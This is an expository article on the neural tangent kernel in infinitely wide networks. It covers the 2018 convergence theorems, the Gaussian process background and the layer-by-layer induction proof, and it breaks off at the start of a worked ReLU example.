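# Convergence of the Neural Tangent Kernel to a Deterministic Limit at Infinite Width

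## The network, its kernel and what was proved in 2018

A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Training by gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error. The neural tangent kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how much a small training step on one shifts the network's output at the other. The kernel starts out random because the parameters do, and it can change at every step as training changes them. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a non-random function that stays fixed during training and can be computed without building a network.

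The result is appealing because a fixed kernel makes training tractable. Gradient descent on a deep network is a nonlinear process in millions of parameters. With a fixed kernel and a squared-error loss, the network's outputs follow a linear differential equation of a kind statisticians already knew from kernel methods, an older family of algorithms that predict at a new point by weighing its similarity to the training points. How far this applies to actual networks depends on the theorem's conditions, starting with how the network scales its weights.

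### The network and its scaling

The theorem concerns fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. Number the layers from 0 (the input) to $L$ (the output) and let layer $\ell$ have $n_\ell$ neurons. The depth $L$ counts layers of weights, so a network of depth $L$ has $L-1$ hidden layers, and a network of depth 1 has none. The widths $n_1,\dots,n_{L-1}$ of the hidden layers go to infinity in the theorem, while the input dimension $n_0$ and the number of outputs $n_L$ stay fixed. For an input $x$ the network computes

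$$\alpha^{(0)}(x)=x,\qquad \tilde\alpha^{(\ell+1)}(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_\ell}}\,W^{(\ell)}\alpha^{(\ell)}(x)+\beta\, b^{(\ell)},\qquad \alpha^{(\ell)}(x)=\sigma\big(\tilde\alpha^{(\ell)}(x)\big).$$

Here $W^{(\ell)}$ is a matrix of weights, $b^{(\ell)}$ is a vector of biases, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. Common choices of $\sigma$ are tanh and ReLU, the function $\max(0,u)$. The preactivation $\tilde\alpha$ is a neuron's weighted input before $\sigma$ acts on it, and the network function $f$ is the preactivation of the last layer. All weights and biases start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the constant $\beta>0$ scales the biases.

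The factor $1/\sqrt{n_\ell}$ keeps the variance of each neuron's preactivation of order one at any width. A neuron adds up $n_\ell$ terms with random signs, so without the factor the variance would be proportional to $n_\ell$.

Most software leaves the factor $1/\sqrt{n_\ell}$ out of the formula and draws the weights with variance $1/n_\ell$. The two conventions can represent the same functions, and if the bias variances match, they also give the same distribution of functions at initialization. They behave differently under training because their derivatives differ. In the convention above, called the NTK parameterization, the derivative of the output with respect to a weight is $1/\sqrt{n_\ell}$ times the usual one, and the derivative with respect to a bias is $\beta$ times the usual one. The kernel multiplies two such derivatives, so the contributions of weights and biases to it are multiplied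 by $1/n_\ell$ and $\beta^2$ respectively.

In their experiments, Jacot and colleagues set $\beta=0.1$ and used a learning rate (the size of a gradient step) of 1.0, which is large by ordinary standards. They remark that the result behaves much like a conventional network of width 100 with a learning rate of 0.01. This agrees with the scaling at width 100, where the weights have a factor of $1/n=0.01$ and the biases a factor of $\beta^2=0.01$. Without a small $\beta$, the biases of a very wide network would dominate its training, because each weight's influence shrinks with width and a bias's does not.

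### What was known about untrained networks

The history of the result begins with wide networks that were not trained by gradient descent. Neal (1994) studied them in Bayesian statistics, where one puts a probability distribution on a model's parameters before seeing data. A distribution over connection weights has no direct meaning, so Neal asked what distribution over functions it implies. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed output weights, this distribution becomes a Gaussian process in the limit of infinitely many neurons, meaning that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The usual reference is Neal's 1996 book, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*.

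This follows from the central limit theorem. With one hidden layer, the output is a sum of one term per neuron, the terms are independent and identically distributed, and the scaling gives the sum a finite variance. A covariance function then describes the limit completely. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams called Neal's argument an existence proof because it did not supply that covariance function. Williams derived the function for certain activation functions and weight distributions.

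Extending the result to deeper networks took another two decades. Neurons in the second hidden layer all sum signals from the same finite first layer, so their preactivations are only approximately Gaussian and only approximately independent, and the simple central limit argument no longer covers the next layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, avoided this difficulty by making the hidden layers infinitely wide one at a time, starting with the first, so that each layer receives an exact Gaussian process as input. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, let all hidden layers grow together, at possibly different rates, for any activation function that grows at most linearly. An earlier version of their proof required ReLU and particular growth rates.

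In the NTK parameterization the covariance of the limiting process, the Gaussian process kernel $\Sigma^{(L)}$, follows from a recursion over layers:

$$\Sigma^{(1)}(x,x')=\frac{1}{n_0}\,x\cdot x'+\beta^2,\qquad \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big]+\beta^2,$$

where $(u,v)$ is a pair of jointly normal variables with mean zero, whose variances and covariance are the values of $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ at $x$ and $x'$. Some of this was older than the proofs. Cho and Saul had published the recursion for ReLU-type activations in 2009, though by an argument that Matthews and colleagues judge to be erroneous.

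These limit theorems concern random networks, and their natural use was Bayesian inference, in which the Gaussian process is conditioned on the data to make predictions. Lee and colleagues compared such predictions with those of networks trained by gradient descent and found that the trained networks' accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process as width grew, but they had no theory of training to explain this. Other researchers had recently begun to analyse training in wide networks with a single hidden layer, but Jacot and colleagues knew of no earlier analysis for deep networks.

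### How the kernel enters

The starting point is an identity that holds for any differentiable model. Suppose a network has a single output, training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and a loss $C$ that averages an error over those inputs. The training direction $d_t$ is the function whose value at $x_i$ is minus the derivative of the error at $x_i$ with respect to the output there, at time $t$. For squared error, $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, this value is $y_i-f_t(x_i)$, the amount by which the output still has to rise to reach its target.

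Now let the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, which turns it into a differential equation, gradient flow. Each parameter $\theta_p$ moves against the derivative of the loss, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{d\theta_p}{dt}=-\frac{\partial C}{\partial\theta_p}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\partial f_t(x_i)}{\partial\theta_p}\,d_t(x_i).$$

The output at an arbitrary input $x$ changes because all the parameters change. A further use of the chain rule gives

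$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=\sum_p\frac{\partial f_t(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\frac{d\theta_p}{dt}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,d_t(x_i),\qquad \Theta_t(x,x')=\sum_p\frac{\partial f_t(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\frac{\partial f_t(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

The function $\Theta_t$ is the empirical kernel, which is the neural tangent kernel of the finite network with its parameters at time $t$. The derivation holds for any width and any input $x$, so the kernel governs predictions on new inputs as well as the fit to the training data.

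For squared error, the equation is $\dot r=-\tfrac1N K_t r$, where $r$ is the vector of residuals $f_t(x_i)-y_i$ on the training set and $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values on the training inputs. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved this equation in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The loss there sums over the data, so the equation has no factor of $1/N$. The proof is part of a complete formal treatment of networks with one hidden layer.

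Squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, are both convex in the network's outputs, so any local minimum with respect to the outputs is also global. Squared error is convex because it is a sum of parabolas, one for each training point. The same losses are usually not convex in the parameters, because the outputs depend nonlinearly on them. For example, take a network with two weights, $f(x)=a\,w\,x$, and one training point $x=1$ with label $1$. The loss $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$ is zero at $a=w=1$ and at $a=w=-1$, but it is $\tfrac12$ at their midpoint, $a=w=0$, so it is not convex. The gradient is also zero at the midpoint, so gradient descent started exactly there would never leave.

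Along the flow, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}d_t(x_i)\,\Theta_t(x_i,x_j)\,d_t(x_j),$$

which is never positive, because a matrix of inner products has no negative eigenvalues. If the kernel is positive definite, meaning that its matrix on distinct inputs has only positive eigenvalues, the loss falls strictly until $d_t$ is zero on every training point. In the two-weight example the kernel at $x=1$ is $a^2+w^2$, which is zero at the stuck point. With a kernel that is positive definite and does not change, this cannot happen, and squared error falls to zero exponentially fast.

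### A model whose kernel cannot change

Before turning to networks, Jacot and colleagues work through a simpler model that has every property they want. It follows the random features method of Rahimi and Recht, a way of approximating a kernel by sampling. Choose a target kernel $K$, draw $P$ random functions $f^{(1)},\dots,f^{(P)}$ independently from a distribution for which $\mathbb{E}[f^{(p)}(x)f^{(p)}(x')]=K(x,x')$, and let the model be the weighted sum

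$$f_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum_{p=1}^P\theta_p\,f^{(p)}(x).$$

Training adjusts the coefficients $\theta_p$ and leaves the functions alone. The derivative of the output with respect to $\theta_p$ is $f^{(p)}(x)/\sqrt P$, so the tangent kernel of this model is

$$\tilde K(x,x')=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^P f^{(p)}(x)\,f^{(p)}(x').$$

The kernel does not depend on the coefficients, so it stays the same throughout training. It is random because the functions are random, but it is an average of $P$ independent terms with mean $K(x,x')$, so by the law of large numbers it converges to $K(x,x')$ as $P$ grows. If the individual terms have finite variance, the typical error falls like $1/\sqrt P$. For large $P$, gradient descent on the coefficients is therefore nearly the same as gradient descent on the outputs with the fixed kernel $K$.

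Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) started with the same linear model when they presented the theorem in lecture slides. They note that with fewer features than training points, the loss is strictly convex in the coefficients and has a unique solution. This convexity in the parameters is specific to linear models.

### The kernel of a network with one hidden layer

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, and its kernel depends on them. The simplest case already displays the difference. Take one hidden layer of width $n$, leave out the biases and absorb the constant $1/\sqrt{n_0}$ into the input:

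$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Neuron $j$ has an input weight vector $w_j$ and an output weight $a_j$. The derivative of $f(x)$ with respect to $a_j$ is $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt n$, and with respect to $w_j$ it is $a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt n$. Multiplying the derivatives at two inputs and adding over all parameters gives

$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\Big[\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')+a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Big].$$

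This is an average over neurons, with the same $1/n$ in front as in the random-features model. The part without $a_j^2$ comes from training the output weights, the part with it from training the input weights. At initialization the neurons are independent, so the average converges to its expectation,

$$\Theta_\infty(x,x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x')\big]\;x\cdot x',$$

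where $a_j^2$ has dropped out because its mean is 1 and it is independent of $w_j$. Zhu uses nearly the same network but draws each neuron twice, with output weights $+1$ and $-1$. Then $a_j^2$ is exactly 1 and the initial output is exactly zero. The price is that the kernel averages only $n/2$ independent terms.

For ReLU and inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide, $1/(2\pi)\approx0.16$ when they are at right angles, and 0 when they point in opposite directions. When the inputs coincide, each neuron's contribution has mean 1 and variance 3, so the kernel of a random network of width $n$ typically differs from the limit by $\sqrt{3/n}$, which is about 0.17 at width 100 and 0.017 at width 10,000.

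So far the argument is the same as for random features. The difference is that the average here contains $a_j$ and $w_j$, which change during training. The kernel changes with them, so the equation for the outputs can't be solved on its own, because computing $\Theta_t$ requires the parameters at time $t$. In a deep network of finite width, the terms of the average are also dependent at initialization, because all neurons in a later hidden layer take input from the same earlier neurons. A proof for deep networks has to handle this dependence and then show that the parameters move enough to fit the data but too little to change the kernel.

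### The two theorems

Jacot and colleagues proved in Theorem 1 that, before training, a network with very wide hidden layers almost certainly has a kernel close to one particular function, which does not depend on the random draw of its initial parameters. They proved in Theorem 2 that the kernel of such a network remains close to that function during training, over any fixed stretch of time in which the total push on the outputs stays limited.

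The exact statement of Theorem 1 is as follows. Let the network have depth $L$, the NTK parameterization, and a Lipschitz activation function, meaning that $|\sigma(u)-\sigma(v)|\le c\,|u-v|$ for some constant $c$. As $n_1,\dots,n_{L-1}\to\infty$, the empirical kernel at initialization converges in probability:

$$\Theta^{(L)}(x,x')\;\to\;\Theta^{(L)}_\infty(x,x')\;\mathrm{Id}_{n_L}.$$

The limiting kernel $\Theta_\infty^{(L)}$ comes from the recursion

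$$\Theta^{(1)}_\infty=\Sigma^{(1)},\qquad \Theta^{(\ell+1)}_\infty(x,x')=\Theta^{(\ell)}_\infty(x,x')\;\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')+\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x'),$$

where $\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x')=\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)\,\sigma'(v)]$, with the same normal pair $(u,v)$ as in the recursion for $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$. The identity matrix $\mathrm{Id}_{n_L}$ is there because a network with several outputs has a matrix of kernel values for each pair of inputs. In the limit the off-diagonal entries vanish, and an error in one output no longer directly pushes another.

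In the recursion, the added term $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ comes from the last layer's parameters. The product comes from the parameters of all the layers below, whose contribution reaches the output through the derivative of the activation function. With one hidden layer and the simplifications made earlier, the recursion reproduces the formula for $\Theta_\infty$ given there. Depth, activation function, initialization variance and $\beta$ determine the limiting kernel, which does not depend on the labels or the loss. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives the recursion in the same form in its review of the field.

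For Theorem 2, let $\sigma$ also be twice differentiable with a bounded second derivative, and let the parameters follow the flow with training direction $d_t$. Measure the size of $d_t$ by its root mean square over the training inputs, $\lVert d_t\rVert$. Let $T$ be any time for which the integral $\int_0^T\lVert d_t\rVert\,dt$ stays stochastically bounded as the widths grow: for every small probability $\varepsilon$ there is a bound, the same for all large widths, that the integral exceeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Then, as $n_1,\dots,n_{L-1}\to\infty$,

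$$\Theta^{(L)}_t(x,x')\;\to\;\Theta^{(L)}_\infty(x,x')\;\mathrm{Id}_{n_L}\qquad\text{uniformly for } t\in[0,T],$$

and the outputs follow the equation of the previous subsections with the limiting kernel in place of the empirical one:

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Theta^{(L)}_\infty(x,x_i)\,d_t(x_i).$$

Under squared error this equation is linear and has an explicit solution. The initial error splits into components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, and each component decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. These rates can differ greatly. On a batch of 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using a network of width 10,000 to approximate the infinite one, Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457 and a next one of 0.00108. The error along the leading component, which is nearly a constant function, therefore falls by a factor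 of $e$ in about 22 units of time, while the error along the next component takes more than 900.

| Condition | Theorem 1: initialization | Theorem 2: training |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Lipschitz | Lipschitz and twice differentiable, with bounded second derivative |
| Parameters at the start | independent standard normal, NTK parameterization | the same |
| Depth | fixed | fixed |
| Hidden widths | all to infinity; one layer after another in the proof | the same |
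| Data | a finite set of inputs | a finite training set |
| Training | none | gradient flow, or another flow with direction $d_t$, on all layers |
| Size of the training direction | no condition | $\int_0^T\lVert d_t\rVert\,dt$ stochastically bounded |
| Time | $t=0$ | $0\le t\le T$, with $T$ fixed while the widths grow |
| Convergence | in probability | in probability, uniformly over $[0,T]$ |

The difference in the first row matters in practice because Theorem 1 covers ReLU but Theorem 2, as stated, does not. ReLU is Lipschitz, and its missing derivative at zero does not affect the expectations in Theorem 1, but Theorem 2 requires a second derivative, which ReLU also lacks at zero. Jacot and colleagues still used ReLU in all their experiments, and remark that the smoothness conditions simplify the proofs and do not seem strictly necessary.

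Squared error easily satisfies the condition on the training direction. In this case $\lVert d_t\rVert$ is the root-mean-square error on the training set, which cannot grow under gradient flow, so the integral is at most $T$ times the initial error. The initial error is stochastically bounded because the initial outputs have a Gaussian limit. The general wording also allows directions that are not the gradient of a fixed loss. The paper's example is a generative adversarial network, where a second network, training at the same time, supplies the direction.

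Convergence in probability means that, for any fixed tolerance, the probability that the kernel differs from its limit by more than that tolerance goes to zero. The Gaussian process limit, by contrast, is convergence in distribution. Two infinitely wide networks with different random initializations have the same kernel but start as different functions, and after training with squared error, their predictions away from the training data generally still differ. On a finite dataset, convergence at each pair of inputs is equivalent to convergence of the whole kernel matrix, where the error is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the matrix and its limit. Uniform convergence over a continuous region of inputs is a stronger claim, which *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) credits to Arora and colleagues' 2019 work.

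Neither theorem proves that the limiting kernel is positive definite, which requires a separate argument. In the 2018 conference proceedings, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler said only that this was natural to expect for a large family of activation functions and data. In a later version of the paper, they proved it for inputs on the unit sphere, with any non-polynomial Lipschitz activation function and any depth of at least 2.

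The theorems also give no convergence rate, so they do not specify how wide a network must be for its kernel to come within a given distance of the limit. The main text does not fix the order in which the widths grow, but the proofs in the appendix send $n_1$ to infinity first, then $n_2$, and so on up the network. Jacot and colleagues chose this order because it makes the arguments much simpler.

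## Why the kernel is deterministic at initialization

The law of large numbers applies directly to the kernel of a network with one hidden layer, but not to that of a deeper network, because the neurons in a later layer are dependent. Jacot and colleagues therefore use induction on depth. They treat all but the last layer of weights as a smaller network whose limit they already know, and they let the widths go to infinity one layer at a time, starting with the first, so that each layer's neurons have become independent by the time they average over them.

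### The three recursions

For a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, the three recursions run over the layers together, starting from $\Theta_\infty^{(1)}=\Sigma^{(1)}$:

$$\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)]+\beta^2,\qquad \dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}=\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)\,\sigma'(v)],\qquad \Theta_\infty^{(\ell+1)}=\Theta_\infty^{(\ell)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}+\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}.$$

The normal pair $(u,v)$ represents the preactivations of a single neuron in layer $\ell$ at the two inputs. ReLU has slope 1 when the preactivation is positive and 0 when it is negative, so $\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is the probability that a neuron is active on both inputs.

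In the recursion for $\Theta_\infty^{(\ell+1)}$, the term $\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}$ is the last layer's contribution and the product is the contribution of the layers below it. If the network stopped at layer $\ell$, its kernel would be $\Theta_\infty^{(\ell)}$. If only the last layer were trained, the limiting kernel would be $\Sigma^{(L)}$ and the network would be a random-features model.

Substituting the recursion into itself separates the contributions of the individual layers:

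$$\Theta_\infty^{(L)}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Sigma^{(\ell)}\prod_{m=\ell+1}^{L}\dot\Sigma^{(m)}.$$

The term with index $\ell$ comes from the weights and biases of layer $\ell$, and it includes one slope factor for each activation function between that layer and the output.

Each step of the recursion requires only three numbers from the layer below: the variance at $x$, the variance at $x'$ and the covariance. A two-dimensional normal distribution is enough, so, as Jacot and colleagues point out, the proof never relies on the existence of a Gaussian process on the whole input space.

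### The preactivations of a wide layer

The slopes and activations in these formulas depend on the preactivations, so the first step is to find the preactivations' distribution. Jacot and colleagues prove the Gaussian process limit again in their own setting, then reuse the argument in their kernel proof.

At depth 1, the $k$-th output is

$$f_k(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}W^{(0)}_{kj}x_j+\beta\,b^{(0)}_k,$$

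which is a weighted sum of independent normal variables and therefore exactly Gaussian. Its covariance at $x$ and $x'$ is $\Sigma^{(1)}(x,x')$. Different outputs have different weights and biases, so they are independent.

Now suppose the claim holds at depth $L$, meaning that as $n_1,\dots,n_{L-1}$ go to infinity, the $n_L$ outputs of a network of depth $L$ become independent Gaussian processes with covariance $\Sigma^{(L)}$. Applying $\sigma$ to these outputs turns them into a hidden layer, and adding a new layer of weights on top gives a network of depth $L+1$.

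Hold the activations $\alpha^{(L)}$ of that hidden layer fixed for a moment. The new weights and biases are independent of them, so each new output is again a weighted sum of independent normal variables with fixed coefficients. Given the activations, the outputs are therefore independent and exactly Gaussian at any width $n_L$, and each has the covariance

$$\tilde\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x')=\frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i=1}^{n_L}\sigma\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(x)\big)\,\sigma\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(x')\big)+\beta^2.$$

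This conditional covariance is still random because the activations are. It is an average over neurons that become independent and identically distributed as the widths of the lower layers go to infinity. As $n_L$ then goes to infinity, it converges to the constant $\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x')$ by the law of large numbers. The conditional distribution of the outputs then no longer depends on the activations, so the outputs have the same Gaussian distribution without the conditioning. The argument does not use the central limit theorem because the weights are already Gaussian.

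At finite width, two outputs of one network are uncorrelated but not independent. They have the same random variance, so if the last hidden layer happens to have large activations, all outputs tend to be large. A lemma in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) gives the size of this effect for ReLU networks without biases. The ratio of the squared length of a layer's activation vector to that of the layer below has a variance of $5/n$ times its squared mean, where $n$ is the width. The last hidden layer alone therefore makes the outputs' common variance fluctuate by about 22% at width 100 and about 2.2% at width 10,000.

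### The induction for the kernel

The kernel proof starts from the same network without hidden layers. The derivative of $f_k(x)$ with respect to $W^{(0)}_{kj}$ is $x_j/\sqrt{n_0}$, the derivative with respect to $b^{(0)}_k$ is $\beta$, and the weights of the other outputs have no effect on $f_k$. Multiplying the derivatives at two inputs and adding over the parameters gives

$$\Theta^{(1)}_{kk'}(x,x')=\delta_{kk'}\Big(\frac{1}{n_0}\,x\cdot x'+\beta^2\Big)=\delta_{kk'}\,\Sigma^{(1)}(x,x'),$$

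where $\delta_{kk'}$ is 1 if $k=k'$ and 0 otherwise. No parameter appears on the right-hand side. The kernel is the same for every random draw, and there is no limit to take.

For the induction step, assume that the kernel of a network of depth $L$ converges to $\delta_{ii'}\,\Theta_\infty^{(L)}$ as $n_1,\dots,n_{L-1}$ go to infinity, and consider a network of depth $L+1$. Its kernel is a sum over parameters, so it splits into one sum over the last layer's parameters $W^{(L)}$ and $b^{(L)}$ and another over the parameters $\tilde\theta$ of the layers below.

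The derivative of $f_k(x)$ with respect to the last-layer weight $W^{(L)}_{ki}$ is $\alpha^{(L)}_i(x)/\sqrt{n_L}$, so these weights contribute $\delta_{kk'}\tilde\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x')$ to the kernel. Here $\tilde\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x')$ is the conditional covariance from the previous argument, which converges to $\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x')$.

A parameter $\tilde\theta_p$ further down affects the output only through the preactivations of layer $L$. By the chain rule,

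$$\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial\tilde\theta_p}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_L}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_L}W^{(L)}_{ki}\,\sigma'\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(x)}{\partial\tilde\theta_p}.$$

The kernel multiplies this by the same expression for output $k'$ at input $x'$ and adds over $p$. Each of the two factors is a sum over neurons, so their product is a sum over pairs of neurons. For a given pair $(i,i')$, adding up the products of the derivatives of $\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(x)$ and $\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_{i'}(x')$ over all $p$ yields exactly the kernel of the smaller network, with the two neurons as its outputs. The lower layers therefore contribute

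$$\frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i,i'=1}^{n_L}W^{(L)}_{ki}\,W^{(L)}_{k'i'}\;\sigma'\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(x)\big)\,\sigma'\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_{i'}(x')\big)\;\Theta^{(L)}_{ii'}(x,x').$$

This sum has $n_L^2$ terms but only $n_L$ in the denominator. Nearly all of the terms come from pairs of different neurons, and if they stayed, the result would not be an average over neurons. They drop out because $n_L$ stays fixed while $n_1,\dots,n_{L-1}$ go to infinity, which leaves a finite number of pairs. By the induction hypothesis, $\Theta^{(L)}_{ii'}$ goes to zero for every pair with $i\ne i'$, so the sum over these pairs also goes to zero.

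If the widths grew together, the number of unequal pairs would grow while their kernel values shrank, but their contributions would tend to cancel because the weights have random signs. For $i\neq i'$ the weights $W^{(L)}_{ki}$ and $W^{(L)}_{k'i'}$ are independent with mean zero, so an unequal pair contributes zero on average. If the slopes are at most 1 and the entries $\Theta^{(L)}_{ii'}$ for unequal pairs are at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the variance of their total contribution is at most $2\varepsilon^2$, however many neurons there are. *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization* (2020) also analyzes the double sum through its mean and variance, for weight matrices initialized as random orthogonal matrices. Jacot and colleagues do not need this calculation for their sequential limit, and other papers, such as *Tensor Programs II* (2020), prove the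 joint limit.

With the unequal pairs gone, what is left is an ordinary average over the neurons of layer $L$:

$$\Theta^{(L)}_\infty(x,x')\;\frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{i=1}^{n_L}W^{(L)}_{ki}\,W^{(L)}_{k'i}\;\sigma'\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(x)\big)\,\sigma'\big(\tilde\alpha^{(L)}_i(x')\big).$$

The lower widths are already infinite, so the preactivations of different neurons are independent, and the weights are independent of the preactivations. As $n_L$ goes to infinity, the law of large numbers replaces the average by its expectation, in which the weights and slopes separate. The slopes give $\dot\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x')$ and the weights give $\mathbb{E}[W_{ki}W_{k'i}]=\delta_{kk'}$. Adding the last layer's part completes the induction:

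$$\Theta^{(L+1)}_{kk'}\;\to\;\delta_{kk'}\Big(\Theta_\infty^{(L)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(L+1)}+\Sigma^{(L+1)}\Big).$$

The factor $\delta_{kk'}$ means that different outputs decouple. They use the same hidden neurons but with independent weights of random sign, so the products $W_{ki}W_{k'i}$ cancel in the average. The proof also relies on this decoupling when the network gets another layer. The outputs then become hidden neurons, and the vanishing entries for $k\neq k'$ remove the unequal pairs from the next double sum.

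### Taking one limit after another

Jacot and colleagues' proof is about a page long and omits a technical point. The law of large numbers applies to variables that are exactly independent and identically distributed, but the neurons of layer $L$ are so only when the lower layers are infinitely wide, and every layer of an actual network in the sequence has finite width.

Eilers, Memmesheimer and Goedeke (2024) write this step out in *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning*. They describe the network's growth by a schedule that assigns a width to every hidden layer at each stage $m=1,2,3,\dots$. For any number $k$ of neurons in layer $L$, the lower layers are wide enough from some stage on that the normalized sum over these neurons is within $1/k$, in a suitable distance between probability distributions, of the same sum over $k$ ideal, independent neurons. They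 then set the width of layer $L$ at each stage to the largest $k$ for which the lower layers are already wide enough. This width still goes to infinity, but perhaps much more slowly than the widths below it. They therefore prove the theorem for at least one schedule, but don't determine how much faster the lower layers have to grow.

Eilers and colleagues also found a gap in the induction when it is stated in terms of schedules. The step from $L$ to $L+1$ uses both the Gaussian limit of the preactivations and the convergence of the smaller network's kernel, but a schedule that works for the preactivations might not work for the kernel. Choosing the larger of the two widths in every layer doesn't obviously help, because neither result is known to hold for the combined schedule. They suggest proving both results as a single statement, but assume for simplicity that a common schedule exists.

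The gap seems harmless for the theorem as Jacot and colleagues meant it. If we take the limits one after another, the errors in the preactivations and the kernel both vanish in the same iterated limit, and so does their sum. We therefore don't need to find a common schedule for increasing the layer widths.

### What the activation function has to satisfy

This proof works for any Lipschitz activation function $\sigma$. If $c$ is its Lipschitz constant, then $|\sigma(u)| \le |\sigma(0)| + c\,|u|$. So $\sigma(u)$ has finite variance when $u$ is normal, and $\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ is finite in every layer. The derivative satisfies $|\sigma'| \le c$ wherever it exists, so $\dot\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ is also finite.

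The activation function's derivative need not exist everywhere. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable except on a set of length zero, and a normal variable with positive variance lands in such a set with probability zero. The variance is positive because $\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x)$ is at least $\beta^2$. Without biases, the input $x=0$ would make every preactivation zero, where ReLU has no derivative. The second derivative doesn't matter at initialization because it describes how slopes change when preactivations move, which they haven't yet done.

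There is one more detail to check for ReLU. The proof passes from the preactivations of a finite network to their Gaussian limit inside $\sigma'$, which has a jump at zero. Convergence in distribution survives the application of a discontinuous function as long as the limit lands on the discontinuities with probability zero, and here it does. Eilers and colleagues prove the theorem on this basis for every activation function that, like its derivative, grows at most linearly and is continuous except for finitely many jumps, with the caveat that the derivative really is the derivative of $\sigma$ in the ordinary kernel. (Their more general kernel also allows a substitute.)

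With a single hidden layer, even the Lipschitz condition is stronger than necessary. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has a version of the theorem that requires only that $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ grow at most linearly. For example, $\sin(u^2)$ meets this condition but is not Lipschitz, because its slope $2u\cos(u^2)$ is unbounded. This version also gives almost sure convergence, which is stronger than convergence in probability.

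Jumps in $\sigma$ itself are a different matter. Take the sign function, which is $-1$ for negative and $+1$ for positive arguments, and approximate it by $\mathrm{erf}(mu)$, a smooth S-shaped curve that gets steeper as $m$ grows. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) gives closed formulas for $m=1$. Rescaling them for preactivations of variance 1 gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)^2]=\frac{4m^2}{\pi\sqrt{1+4m^2}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)\,\sigma'(v)]=\frac{4m^2}{\pi(1+2m^2)}\quad\text{for independent }u,v.$$

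As $m$ increases from 2 to 5 to 20, the value for an input with itself rises from about 1.2 to 3.2 to 12.7, and it keeps growing in proportion to $m$. For two inputs with independent preactivations, the value rises from 0.57 to 0.62 to 0.64 and levels off at $2/\pi$. Steep slopes occur only in a narrow range of preactivations, so a steep slope for one input reliably comes with a steep slope for the other only when the two inputs are the same.

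Eilers and colleagues showed that in a network of depth $L$, the kernel of an input with itself grows like $m^{L-1}$, while the kernel of two different inputs generally stays finite. In their experiments, with two hidden layers of width 10 to 1,000, the random kernels approached the limiting kernel for all three values of $m$, but more slowly for the steeper functions. The sign function itself has no finite limiting kernel in this sense. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so ordinary gradient descent would not train the lower layers.

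### An example in numbers

For ReLU, both expectations in the recursion have closed forms. Let $\theta$ be the angle whose cosine is the correlation of $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x')}{\sqrt{\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x,x)\,\Sigma^{(\ell)}(x',x')}}.$$

Then

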